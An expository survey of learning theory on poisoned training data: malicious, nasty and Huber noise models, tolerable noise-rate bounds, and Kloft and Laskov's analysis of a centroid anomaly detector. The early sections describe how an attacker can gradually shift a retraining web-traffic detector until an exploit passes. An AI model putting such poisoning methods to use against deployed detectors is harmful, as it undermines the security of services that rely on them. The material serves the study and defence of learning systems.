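# Malicious noise in learning theory and the limits of poisoning tolerance

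## Learning when some training examples come from an attacker

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so an attacker who can add examples to its training data has some control over what it learns. This kind of attack is called poisoning. Researchers in learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proving what a learner can and cannot achieve with given data, have studied the problem since 1985 under the name malicious noise. Some theorems give the share of bad data beyond which every learner fails. Others give the number of bad examples an attacker needs to cause a given mistake in a particular learner.

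An anomaly detector in front of a web server learns what ordinary requests look like and raises an alarm at any request too unlike them. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, studied such a detector using 2,950 real, harmless requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and 69 attacks generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing break-ins. They treated each request as a string of bytes and as one data point. Ordinary traffic changes over time, so the detector has to keep retraining on live requests, which anybody can send. An outsider with an exploit that the detector would catch today can first send a series of slightly odd requests. The detector accepts each one and retrains on it, and its boundary moves outwards until the exploit falls inside.

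Testing a detector against known attacks reveals little about how it would handle an attack that nobody has tried yet. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that experiments cannot establish security, because they show what happens on average and security concerns what might happen. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, expected attack-by-attack evaluation to end in an arms race, with adversaries devising attacks that the evaluation had left out. A theorem that covers every strategy available to the attacker avoids this problem, but it requires assumptions about what the attacker can do.

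### What a learner can promise when the data are honest

The theory builds on the probably approximately correct (PAC) model. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced this model to study how a machine could learn a concept in a reasonable number of steps without anyone programming it in.

Suppose that a request has only one feature, its length, and that a request is harmless exactly when its length lies between two limits unknown to the learner. The true rule is then an interval on a line, and the set of all intervals, any of which could be the rule, is the learner's *concept class*. A *training example* is a point on the line with a label, positive if the point lies inside the hidden interval and negative if it lies outside. The learner uses a number of these examples to produce a *hypothesis*, its guess at the rule. The *error* of the hypothesis is the probability that it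 mislabels a new point from the same source as the training examples.

A PAC learner takes two further inputs, both between 0 and 1. The accuracy parameter ε limits the error the user will accept, and the confidence parameter δ limits the probability that the learner fails, since any random sample can be unrepresentative. For every rule in the class and every probability distribution over the points, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is below ε. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li use a slightly different version, with one source of positive examples and another of negative ones, and require an error below ε on each.

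For intervals the guarantee is easy to work out. Let the learner output the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. With honest data this interval always lies inside the true one, so the learner can err only by cutting off too much at the two ends. Mark off a strip at each end of the true interval, just wide enough to hold probability ε/2. The error can exceed ε only if at least one strip received no example. A given strip stays empty through m independent examples with probability (1 − ε/2)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/2), and there are two strips, so the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εm/2). This falls to δ when

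$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Seventy-four examples are enough to keep the error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, however request lengths are distributed.

Learning a more flexible class of rules takes more data. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some rule in the class produces exactly that labelling, and d is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Intervals on a line, for example, can shatter two points, because an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. They cannot shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so d = 2. The number of honest examples a PAC learner needs grows roughly in proportion to d. If a class can shatter sets of any size,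 as unions of arbitrarily many intervals can, d is infinite and no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution.

### The assumption that poisoning breaks

Kearns and Li explain that a guarantee can hold for every distribution because the same source supplies the training examples and the later test. Some kinds of example may be too rare for the learner to see in training, but they will also rarely appear in the test, so ignoring them adds almost no error. This argument assumes that future data follow the same distribution as the training set, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity.

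Suppose an attacker adds one forged example to the 74 honest ones, a point far to the right of the true interval with a positive label. The shortest interval around the positive examples now stretches to the forgery, and the learner accepts everything in between. In the worst case, where almost all the real traffic lies in that gap, one bad example in 75 raises the error from under 10 percent to nearly 100. The forged point can be one that the honest source would never produce. Kearns and Li identify this ability to put heavy weight on examples whose true probability is zero as part of what separates malicious errors from mere mislabelling.

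A better learner could drop the forgery if honest negative examples lie between it and the true interval, because no interval then agrees with all the data and the forgery is the one point that conflicts with the rest. Many forgeries make this harder, since the learner has to choose which examples to reject, and an attacker who controls a large enough share of the data can make a false interval fit as well as the true one. More data does not help against such an attacker, because the number of forgeries grows along with the number of honest examples.

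Statisticians have also developed methods for training and test data that follow different distributions. Kloft and Laskov doubt that these methods suit adversarial training data, because an adversary introduces a specific, worst-case difference between the distributions.

### A detector that learns from its own traffic

The interval learner had labels to work with. An anomaly detector often has only a pile of past requests that its operator presumes harmless, and has to judge new ones by their resemblance to the pile. The *centroid detector* does this in about the simplest way available. It turns each request into a vector **x** of numbers, takes the mean of the n vectors in its training data,

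$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i,$$

and flags a new request if its distance from that mean, ‖**x** − **c**‖, is greater than a fixed radius r. Whatever falls inside the ball of radius r around **c** counts as normal. For the Fraunhofer traffic Kloft and Laskov built the vectors from runs of three consecutive bytes, which gives 256³ or nearly 17 million coordinates, and chose r so that the detector would reject about one harmless training request in a thousand.

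A ball can model normal traffic even when the traffic doesn't form a round cluster, because the method can use a kernel, a function that stands in for the inner product of two vectors. The kernel lets the same rule operate in a transformed space, where a ball can correspond to a complicated region of the original space. Kloft and Laskov put the method's speed at over 3 gigabits of traffic per second on suitable parallel hardware. Engineers have used the method for intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and the analysis of jet-engine vibration.

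Most of these settings require retraining in practice. Network traffic shifts with the time of day, and the calls that programs make to an operating system depend on which applications are running, so a detector fitted only once would raise more and more false alarms. In the extreme case, the detector updates after every data point, which is what "online" means here. Updating a mean takes very little computation. When a new point **x** arrives, a detector that keeps all its data moves its centre from **c** to **c** + (**x** − **c**)/n, where n includes the new point. A detector that holds n fixed can discard an old point **x**ₒ and move to **c** + (**x** − **x**ₒ)/n.

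An attacker can exploit both formulas. In the version that Barreno and colleagues analyse, the detector adds a point to its training data only if it has just classified the point as normal. This precaution keeps out obvious attacks but admits a point at the very edge of the ball. When the detector keeps all its data, such a point moves the centre by r/n in whatever direction the attacker chooses. With n at 1,000, that is a thousandth of the radius, too little for anyone to notice. But the edge of the ball moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out.

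In this model, the attacker can add data but cannot alter or delete what the detector already holds. Kloft and Laskov compare this to having "append" permission on a file without "write" permission. They think it natural for web applications, where an operator can secure the stored data but cannot easily stop strangers from sending more. They also assume the attacker always knows the algorithm and the exact position of the centre. One reason is Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The other is that someone who can listen to traffic on the way to the server can see roughly the same data the detector receives and compute nearly the same mean.

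### Poisoning and evasion

Besides poisoning the training data, an attacker can defeat a learner by *evasion*, in which the attacker leaves training alone and looks for an input that the finished detector already gets wrong. For example, the attacker might disguise an exploit until it resembles an ordinary request. Barreno and colleagues call attacks on training *causative* and attacks that leave it alone *exploratory*. A limit on poisoning does not limit evasion, because a detector that no attacker can change through its training data may still misclassify some inputs.

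Barreno and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker wants. An *integrity* attack gets something harmful accepted. An *availability* attack causes so many errors of every kind that the operator switches the detector off. An attack may also be *targeted*, if the attacker wants to get one particular exploit through, or *indiscriminate*, if any success will do. The creeping attack on the web server is a causative, targeted integrity attack. The single forged example given to the interval learner was closer to an indiscriminate attack, since it made the hypothesis wrong over a wide range of inputs.

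### Three questions about bad data

Bounds on poisoning answer different questions, and a reassuring answer to one of them can sit beside an alarming answer to another.

PAC learning theory studies the highest fraction of bad training examples, η, that any algorithm could tolerate, including algorithms that nobody has invented and those that would take centuries to run. For malicious noise, Kearns and Li showed that η must stay below ε/(1 + ε), so a user who wants 90 percent accuracy (ε = 0.1) can tolerate at most about 9 percent bad examples. An actual product may fail at a much lower fraction, as the interval learner did at one example in 75.

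For a fixed learning algorithm, the number of bad points needed to move the detector by a given distance depends on the algorithm's details. If a centroid detector keeps all its data, the number grows exponentially with the distance, but if it discards old data, the number is only proportional to the distance.

A hypothesis with low PAC error can still accept a particular input chosen by the attacker. PAC error is an average over ordinary traffic, so if a new exploit has probability zero under the honest source, a hypothesis can accept it and still have zero error. For the centroid detector, the displacement of the centre determines whether the exploit is accepted. An exploit that starts 1.5 radii from the centre is accepted once the centre has moved half a radius towards it, so the number of points needed per unit of distance gives the number the attacker needs for that exploit. For most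 learners there is no such simple conversion, and whether a particular input is accepted needs a separate proof.

### From Valiant's conjecture to the detector bounds

Valiant's 1984 model of learning assumed that the training examples contained no errors. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) allowed each example to be wrong with a fixed probability and placed no restriction on the kind of error. He found that an algorithm for learning conjunctions, rules of the form "A and B and C", could tolerate only a small rate of such errors. This led him to suggest, in words that Kearns and Li quote, that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates".

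Kearns and Li presented their paper at a conference in 1988 and published the journal version in 1993. They regarded some of their theorems as formal verification of Valiant's hunch, because the tolerable rate of malicious error is lower than the error the user is willing to accept, for almost any concept class and even with unlimited computing time. They also drew a more hopeful lesson, that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if the error rate is kept small. The hunch also depends on the errors being malicious. Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 that when each label flips at random, efficient algorithms for some nontrivial classes can tolerate flip rates close to one half.

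Kearns and Li had accidental errors in mind as well as deliberate attacks. They mention a teacher who occasionally gets an answer wrong while training an expert system, unreliable communication lines, and hardware that rarely fails but badly corrupts the data when it does. They assumed worst-case errors because the PAC model assumes nothing about where honest examples come from, and they thought it odd to then assume that the errors have some convenient form. An algorithm that tolerates worst-case errors also tolerates accidental ones. Their impossibility results apply less well to accidental errors, because they rely on an adversary who picks exactly the wrong example every time, and accidental faults seldom produce such consistently harmful examples.

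In 1999 Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced a stronger adversary, which they called nasty noise, that sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. Work on detectors began separately, in computer security. Nelson and Joseph analysed the centroid detector with unlimited memory in 2006. Kloft and Laskov then studied detectors that discard old data and attackers who control only part of the traffic, in a 2010 paper with a journal version in 2012. They knew the PAC results but found them of little use for their purpose, because nobody had connected those results to the algorithms practitioners used. They did not expect a single answer to whether machine learning can be secure, and studied one specific attack on one algorithm.

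## Choosing a model of the attacker

Every bound on poisoning assumes a particular attacker and gives no guarantee against a stronger one. The standard models differ in what the attacker sees before acting, which examples it can corrupt, and whether it can remove good data.

These attacker models all start with a clean PAC sample of m correctly labelled points drawn from a distribution P. The noise then corrupts the sample before the learner sees it.

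### Random, malicious, nasty and Huber noise

*Random classification noise* is the mildest model. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate it with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. Sometimes a search misses hidden contraband, or finds contraband that someone else slipped into an innocent traveller's luggage. Formally, the source draws a point from P, and the learner receives it with the wrong label with probability η, which is the same for every example. The point is never altered. The rate η must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

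Errors of this kind do not favour any false rule over the true one. Take a rule that differs from the true rule on a fraction p of points. It contradicts an example when the point lies in that fraction and has the right label, or lies outside it and has the wrong one, so the probability of a contradiction is

$$p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\eta = \eta + p(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule contradicts only a fraction η of the examples. At η = 0.1, it contradicts 10 percent of them, while a rule that is wrong on a tenth of all points contradicts 18 percent, and the difference is detectable in a large enough sample. Angluin and Laird thought the model appropriate where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, unreliable one labels them. It does not describe a noisy transmission line, which can garble the point as well as the label.

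In *malicious noise*, each example depends on a separate coin flip. With probability 1 − η the learner receives the honest example, and with probability η it receives a point and label of the adversary's choice. Kearns and Li gave this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but assumed that it does not know the honest points still to come. The adversary can react to everything so far, but chance alone determines which honest examples it replaces, so the remaining ones are a smaller but still fair sample from P. A *strong* variant lets the adversary see all m honest examples and all the coin flips before it chooses any replacements, though the flips still determine which examples it may replace.

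*Nasty noise* removes that restriction. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), the adversary looks at the whole sample and replaces any examples it chooses with its own. The only limit is on the number it replaces, which must follow a binomial distribution with parameters m and η, as the number of corrupted examples does under malicious noise. Some later work fixes the number at ηm, rounded down. Kearns and Li had already mentioned an adversary who modifies a fixed fraction of the sample in any manner, which they considered a realistic model of "error bursts" from transmission equipment that malfunctions repeatedly for a short time.

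In *nasty classification noise*, a nasty adversary may change labels but not points. *Agnostic noise* adds the restriction that the adversary must choose which points to mislabel before the source draws any data.

*Huber contamination* comes from robust statistics, where Huber introduced it in 1964. The adversary chooses a distribution Q of outliers in advance, and every example then comes independently from the mixture

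$$(1-\eta)P + \eta Q.$$

The adversary in Huber's contamination model may know P and the true rule but never sees the sample. A malicious adversary can imitate it by drawing from the contaminating distribution Q whenever it gets to supply an example, and a nasty adversary can imitate a malicious one by choosing at random which examples to corrupt. An algorithm that tolerates nasty noise at rate η therefore tolerates malicious noise and Huber contamination at the same rate.

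| Model | What the adversary sees | Which examples it corrupts | Can it remove good data of its choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | There is no adversary | A random share η, labels only | No |
| Huber contamination | The distribution and the true rule, but no data | A random share η, all from one outlier distribution | No |
| Malicious noise | Everything up to the current example | A random share η | No, chance decides which examples disappear |
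| Nasty classification noise | The whole sample | A share η of its choice, labels only | No, but it can mislabel them |
| Nasty noise | The whole sample | A share η of its choice | Yes |

### A rare group in a thousand examples

Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests contains 50 from a rare but decisive group, perhaps the only requests that reach an administrator's login page. At a noise rate of η = 0.1, each kind of noise affects about 100 examples.

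Random classification noise mislabels about 5 of the 50, and the other 45 easily outvote them.

A malicious adversary also replaces only about 5 of the group's 50 examples, because its 100 turns fall at random over the whole sample. The chance that it replaces all 50 is 10⁻⁵⁰. However, it can aim all 100 of its forged examples at the group and give them the wrong label, which leaves about 45 true examples against 100 false ones. A learner that follows the majority label will then be wrong about the group. The attack leaves traces, since the group appears about 145 times instead of 50 and its labels contradict each other. A Huber adversary can do the same damage by concentrating Q on the group.

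A nasty adversary can erase all 50 examples and have about 50 changes left. If it replaces them with ordinary traffic, the learner gets no evidence that the group exists. If it reverses the 50 labels instead, the learner receives a group of the expected size whose labels are consistent but all wrong.

The nasty adversary also needs less noise to outvote the honest examples. Under malicious noise, the forgeries outnumber the surviving honest examples once 1,000η exceeds 50(1 − η), which happens at η ≈ 0.048. A nasty adversary can reach a tie by reversing 25 labels, so η = 0.025 is enough. Each reversal removes a correct label and adds a false one, whereas a malicious forgery replaces an example chosen at random and so usually only adds a false label. The lowest error that any learner with a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee also differs by a factor of about two for small η, since it is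 η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise.

### Matching the model to the attacker's access

No theorem determines which model fits a given system, so these pairings are a judgement. An outsider who can only send traffic can add points but not delete them, as Kloft and Laskov assumed. Malicious noise describes this outsider well if they can observe other people's traffic and respond to it. Huber contamination is enough if they have to plan the whole attack without seeing that traffic. An intruder in the data store can delete and rewrite records after reading them all, so only nasty noise fits. A hostile contractor who labels data that somebody else collected corresponds to nasty classification noise. A careless contractor corresponds to random classification noise, provided that all kinds of example are equally hard to label.

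Some outsiders can remove data without access to the store. If the collector keeps only the newest 10,000 requests, a flood of traffic pushes out honest requests by age, regardless of content, so malicious noise at a higher rate is still a reasonable description. A filter that discards anything resembling a recent attack is more dangerous because it lets an outsider choose which group of requests to remove. The outsider could send attacks that look like the login requests until the filter discards the real login requests too.

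The malicious model can also misrepresent the timing of an attack. It corrupts each example independently with probability η, which spreads the bad data roughly evenly over time, while a real attacker may send it all in one night. This may make little difference to a learner that trains once on a month of data, but for a detector that retrains every hour, the relevant η is the share of bad data in the worst hour.

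When the attacker's access is uncertain, nasty noise is the cautious choice because a guarantee against it also covers the other models. The drawback is that researchers had developed more general tools for building efficient algorithms against malicious noise, and it was unclear whether those tools would also work against nasty noise.

### When tolerance of malicious noise is enough

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the two models for *efficient* algorithms, whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of bits in an example and with 1/ε. Without a limit on computing time, the two models hardly differ. For any class of finite VC dimension, a brute-force search for the rule that contradicts the fewest examples has error proportional to η under both.

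Their first theorem concerns learners that must work for every distribution P, as PAC learning usually requires. If an efficient algorithm learns a class with error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient algorithm learns the same class under nasty noise at the same rate η, with error at most

$$1.01\,\bigl(\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta\bigr).$$

The probability of failure rises from δ to at most 1.01δ, and any constant above 1 could replace 1.01. With η = 0.02 and a malicious-noise learner with error 0.05, the bound for nasty noise is 1.01 × (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.02), or about 0.070. If that learner instead achieves the lowest deterministic error for malicious noise, 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204, the bound is 0.0404, which is 1.01 times the lowest deterministic error for nasty noise, 2η.

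The proof treats the removal of data as a change of distribution. In what Blanc and colleagues call *TV noise*, an adversary removes probability η from the honest distribution P and replaces it with forged probability. The name comes from total variation distance, which measures how much probability one must move to turn one distribution into another. Let P′ be the part of P that remains, rescaled to total one. The learner's data then come from a Huber mixture of P′ and forgeries, with weights 1 − η and η. A learner that tolerates malicious noise under every distribution must tolerate it under P′, so its error on P′ is at most ε. Since P consists of P′ with weight 1 − η and the removed part with weight η, the learner's error on P is at most ε(1 − η) + η, even if its hypothesis is wrong on everything removed.

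In the example of the 50 login requests, P′ is a distribution with no login requests. The learner does well on P′ but may be wrong about every real login request, which would add 5 percentage points to its average error. The theorem allows this because PAC learning bounds only the average error.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that no conversion can avoid the extra η. It considers *randomised* hypotheses, which may toss a coin before labelling an input, and proves that the lowest achievable error is half of η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 3η/2 for nasty noise. Substituting the first figure for ε in ε(1 − η) + η gives exactly the second. At η = 0.02, the conversion turns an error of about 0.0102 into 0.03, and no distribution-independent learner can guarantee less than 0.03 under nasty noise, however much data it has.

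Blanc and colleagues used the equivalence to extend two general methods to nasty noise: smooth boosting and a conversion by Kearns and Li based on repeated runs. Both had been proved only for malicious noise.

### Whether it helps to hide the data

TV noise still differs from nasty noise because the TV adversary must choose its changes to the distribution before the source draws a sample. This adversary is *oblivious*, while one that sees the sample first is *adaptive*. To relate the two, Blanc and colleagues rely on *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024). This is Gregory Valiant, not Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning.

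The remedy is to collect a much larger pool of M examples and run the original algorithm on m of them, picked at random. The adaptive adversary sees the whole pool but does not know which examples the learner will pick. Blanc and Valiant proved that it then has almost no advantage over an oblivious adversary, for any type of corruption that assigns a weight to each change and caps the total. This includes adversaries that only delete examples, only add them, or only change labels. The result also covers malicious noise, which lies between the adaptive and oblivious models because its adversary sees earlier examples but not later ones.

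A small example shows why the proof cannot simply match each adaptive attack with one oblivious attack. Suppose the honest data are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and the adversary can change half of them. An adaptive adversary can look at the pool and turn it into all zeros or all ones, whichever takes fewer changes. A learner that picks two examples from the pool then sees two zeros half the time and two ones half the time, but never one of each. Independent draws from a single distribution cannot produce this pattern, but an oblivious adversary can produce it by first tossing a coin, then corrupting the distribution to "always 0" on heads and "always 1" on tails. Blanc and Valiant showed that subsampling always reduces the adaptive attack to something close to such a random choice among oblivious attacks. If the random choice defeats the learner with some probability, at least one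 of the oblivious attacks in it does so with at least that probability, so a learner that withstands all of them is safe.

The price is in data. If k is the number of values that the adversary may give to any one example, counting the original, and τ is the largest acceptable change in the probability of success, the proof requires

$$M = O\!\left(\frac{m^4(\ln k)^2}{\tau^4}\right).$$

For an algorithm that uses 1,000 examples, an adversary that can only flip labels (k = 2), and τ = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring the constant hidden in the O. The result settles which classes are efficiently learnable in principle, but nobody could collect a pool that large.

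Part of that increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant describe the task of estimating the size of an unknown subset of N values from examples drawn uniformly from it. Roughly √N examples are enough to do this by counting repeats, as in the birthday problem, even if an oblivious adversary deletes some of the data. An adaptive adversary can find and delete the repeats, and the task then takes roughly N examples. The equivalence can fail altogether on infinite domains. Later work found a distribution-learning task that can be solved with finitely many examples under oblivious additions but not under adaptive ones.

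Blanc and Valiant also interpret their theorem to mean that hiding a dataset from the attacker adds little robustness. This supports Kloft and Laskov's assumption that the attacker knows the detector's position, although the theorem relies on sample sizes far larger than those of a working detector.

Subsampling also weakens the guarantee on the failure probability δ, because M grows polynomially as δ shrinks. With uncorrupted data, the usual fix is to run the learner on several separate parts of the data and keep the hypothesis that does best on another part. Blanc and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that this can fail under nasty noise, where the adversary sees all the parts at once and can coordinate its changes. Their method shuffles the data, divides them into groups and trains one hypothesis on each group. For every new input, it picks one of these hypotheses at random and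 uses its answer. The combined predictor's error is the average error of the hypotheses, and they proved that this average is low with high probability even though the groups are not independent.

### When the learner knows the distribution

The step from P to P′ works only for a learner that can handle any distribution. Many algorithms in learning theory assume one known distribution, often the uniform one, and the equivalence fails for them. Blanc and colleagues proved that for any ratio, say 100, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/100. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on them.

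The proof uses a class whose labels encode a secret key. On one part of the domain, the *key side*, the labels form a codeword for the key, with each bit repeated across a block of inputs. On the rest, the *value side*, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, which anyone with the key can compute but no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random labels without it. A learner that recovers the codeword can work out the key and predict every label on the value side.

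Under malicious noise, a learner that knows the distribution also knows roughly how many honest examples of each block should survive, and the adversary can add examples but cannot choose which ones to remove. If a block appears with label 1 about as often as expected or more, and with label 0 less often than that, the bit must be 1. If both labels appear often enough, one group is forged and the learner cannot tell which, so it marks the bit as unknown. The adversary can therefore erase bits but not flip them. The code lets the learner narrow the codeword to a short list despite many erasures, and the learner then tests each candidate against the value side.

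A nasty adversary can flip bits. Blanc and colleagues kept only codewords with very few 1s, so few key-side examples are marked 1 and the adversary can relabel them all. The learner then sees only zeros on the key side, whatever the key is, and every block has the expected number of examples. The nasty attack on the 50 login requests worked the same way, leaving a group of the right size with consistent labels and no sign of tampering.

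The theorem rules out a general conversion for known distributions, but its practical importance is harder to judge. Cryptographic components of this kind seldom appear in a traffic classifier, and the theorem shows only that some noise rate exists for each ratio. In the detailed proof, the nasty noise rate for a guaranteed ratio of 10 is 2⁻⁸⁰, at which an adversary could expect to change one example in about 10²⁴.

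### Algorithms that ignore contradictory examples

The successful learner in that proof used contradictions, meaning two copies of one input with opposite labels, as evidence that the adversary had been there. Many algorithms don't use this evidence. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm *ignores contradictory examples* if adding the pair (**x**, +) and (**x**, −) to its data never changes its output. One example is an algorithm that labels each input by majority vote. Another is any algorithm that uses the data only through averages of g(**x**)·y, where y is +1 or −1 and the algorithm chooses the function g, because the pair's two terms cancel.

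For these algorithms, the tolerable rates of the two kinds of noise differ by a factor of two, even when the distribution is known. If such an algorithm efficiently tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant κ < 1/2 an efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at rate κη on the same distribution, with an error at most 1.01 times as large. For example, if one of these algorithms efficiently tolerates 4 percent malicious noise, then any rate of nasty noise below 2 percent can also be tolerated efficiently.

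In the argument, a malicious adversary simulates a nasty one by using twice as many corrupted examples. The nasty adversary replaces an honest example with a forgery in one change. The malicious adversary cannot delete the honest example, so it adds a copy with the opposite label, and the learner ignores both. It then adds the forgery as a second corrupted example. The learner is then in the same position as under the nasty attack. This version of the argument needs the strong malicious adversary, who sees the whole sample before writing any forgeries. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling connects that adversary to the ordinary one.

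No better factor is possible if one-way functions exist. The proof uses another class with a key side and a value side. Suppose the key side makes up 4.5 percent of the domain. A nasty adversary at a rate of 2.4 percent can relabel half of the key-side examples, which takes 2.25 percent of the data. Every bit of the codeword then has as much evidence for 0 as for 1, so the learner cannot recover the key. A malicious adversary at a rate of 4 percent leaves honest key-side examples amounting to 4.32 percent of the data. It cannot forge enough examples to contradict them all, so enough of the codeword survives for an algorithm that ignores contradictions to find the key. The ratio of the two rates is 0.6, and a similar construction works for any constant ratio above one half.

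Blanc and colleagues left open whether ignoring contradictions is ever a disadvantage in a natural problem. They showed a loss greater than the factor of two only for the class they built to separate the two kinds of noise.

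## Calculating the highest noise rate any learner can tolerate

Under malicious noise, no algorithm with a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate η reaches ε/(1 + ε). Theorem 1 of Kearns and Li proves this for almost every concept class. The only requirements are that two concepts in the class overlap without either containing the other, and that some point lies outside both.

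The proof describes two situations in which different rules are true but the learner receives the same data. Kearns and Li call this the *method of induced distributions*. The induced distribution is the one the learner draws from after the adversary mixes its forgeries with the honest examples.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose again that a request is harmless if its length lies in a certain interval. Rule 1 accepts lengths from 100 to 300 bytes and rule 2 accepts 200 to 400. The proof needs four lengths:

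- u = 150, which only rule 1 accepts
- v = 250, which both rules accept
- w = 350, which only rule 2 accepts
- z = 500, which both rules reject

Kearns and Li's model has separate sources of positive and negative examples, and the learner's error on each can be at most ε. Whenever the learner requests an example, an adversary answers in place of the source with probability η.

In world 1, rule 1 is true. The honest positive source returns u with probability ε and v otherwise, and the honest negative source returns w with probability ε and z otherwise. When the adversary answers a request, it returns w if the request is for a positive example and u if it is for a negative one. In world 2, rule 2 is true, and u and w are swapped in both the honest sources and the adversary's answers.

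The positive examples then have these probabilities:

| Point | World 1 | World 2 | Both worlds at ε = 0.10, η = 0.0909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (1 − η)ε, honest | η, forged | 0.091 |
| v | (1 − η)(1 − ε), honest | (1 − η)(1 − ε), honest | 0.818 |
| w | η, forged | (1 − η)ε, honest | 0.091 |

The two columns agree when

$$\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

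The negative examples agree under the same equation, with z in place of v. For a user who wants 90 percent accuracy on each source, ε = 0.10 and the limit is 0.10/1.10, or 9.09 percent. At that noise rate, honest examples make up the other 90.91 percent of the positive data. A tenth of these fall on the rare point, which is 9.09 percent of the positive data, the same share as the malicious examples.

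The learner's hypothesis must either accept or reject 150-byte requests. Rejecting them gives an error of at least ε on positive examples in world 1, and accepting them gives an error of at least ε on negative examples in world 2, so no hypothesis is good enough in both worlds. Suppose a learner succeeds in world 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. It receives the same data in world 2, so it outputs the same hypotheses with the same probabilities. It therefore fails in world 2 with probability at least 1 − δ, which breaks the guarantee for any δ below one half.

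If η is above the limit, the adversary can return an honest example at random some of the time, lowering the effective noise rate to exactly ε/(1 + ε). A higher noise rate therefore never helps the learner.

Neither more data nor more computing power would help the learner distinguish the two worlds. More data would only make its estimates of the three probabilities in the table more precise, and those probabilities are the same in both worlds. More computing power would not help because any calculation on the data gives the same distribution of answers in both.

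### The lowest error at a given noise rate

Solving the equation for ε gives the lowest error that a learner with a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee at a given rate of malicious noise:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The error bound η/(1 − η) is 1.01 percent at η = 0.01, 5.3 percent at η = 0.05 and 25 percent at η = 0.20. When a third of the data is malicious, it reaches 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Kloft and Laskov's bound for the centroid detector has the same form, with the attacker's share ν in place of η and the displacement D in place of the error.

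Minimum disagreement picks the rule that contradicts the fewest training examples. With enough data, it gets as close to this error as the user likes. The true rule contradicts only forged examples, which are a fraction η of the sample, so the chosen rule contradicts at most that fraction. A rule with error e contradicts about a fraction e of the honest examples, or (1 − η)e of the whole sample. Hence (1 − η)e ≤ η, so e ≤ η/(1 − η). Searching the class for the chosen rule may take impractically long.

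For nasty noise the corresponding limit is 2η, which Bshouty and colleagues proved when they introduced the model. In Blanc's summary of the argument, two rules differ only at a single point, which has probability 2η under the honest distribution. The adversary reverses half of the labels at that point, which uses up its allowance of η. The learner then sees as many positive as negative labels there under either rule, so it cannot tell which is true. Whichever label it predicts there is wrong under one of the rules, giving an error of 2η. This adversary changes only labels, so the limit also applies to nasty classification noise.

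Minimum disagreement also matches this limit. The chosen rule contradicts at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, and the adversary changed at most a fraction η of the examples, so the rule contradicts at most 2η of the original sample. A user who wants an error below 10 percent can tolerate up to 5 percent nasty noise, compared with 9.09 percent malicious noise.

Random classification noise has no comparable limit, because correct labels stay in the majority at any rate below one half. The learner doesn't need to know the rate, because Angluin and Laird showed how to estimate it from the data. But the learner needs more data as the rate rises. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends an earlier result by Laird to show that minimum disagreement needs on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples at a flip rate of 1/2 − Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.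 For intervals (d = 2) and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,000 examples at a flip rate of 40 percent and 200,000 at 49 percent, ignoring constants.

### Learning from harmless examples only

A learner that can ask for only one kind of example tolerates far less noise. Kearns and Li's Theorem 2 bounds the noise rate a learner can tolerate when it sees only positive examples but still needs a low error on both positive and negative ones.

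Conjunctions over 101 yes-or-no features show how the proof works. For each j from 1 to 101, let rule j accept an input exactly when feature j is present. Let v be the input with every feature, and let uᵢ be the input with every feature except feature i. Rule j accepts v and every uᵢ except uⱼ.

In world j, rule j is true. The honest positive source returns v with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the 100 inputs uᵢ that rule j accepts. The only negative input that ever occurs is uⱼ, and the adversary inserts it among the positive examples whenever it can. With t rules, where t = 101 here, each acceptable uᵢ appears with probability (1 − η)ε/(t − 1) and the forged uⱼ with probability η. These are equal when

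$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{t-1+\varepsilon} < \frac{\varepsilon}{t-1}.$$

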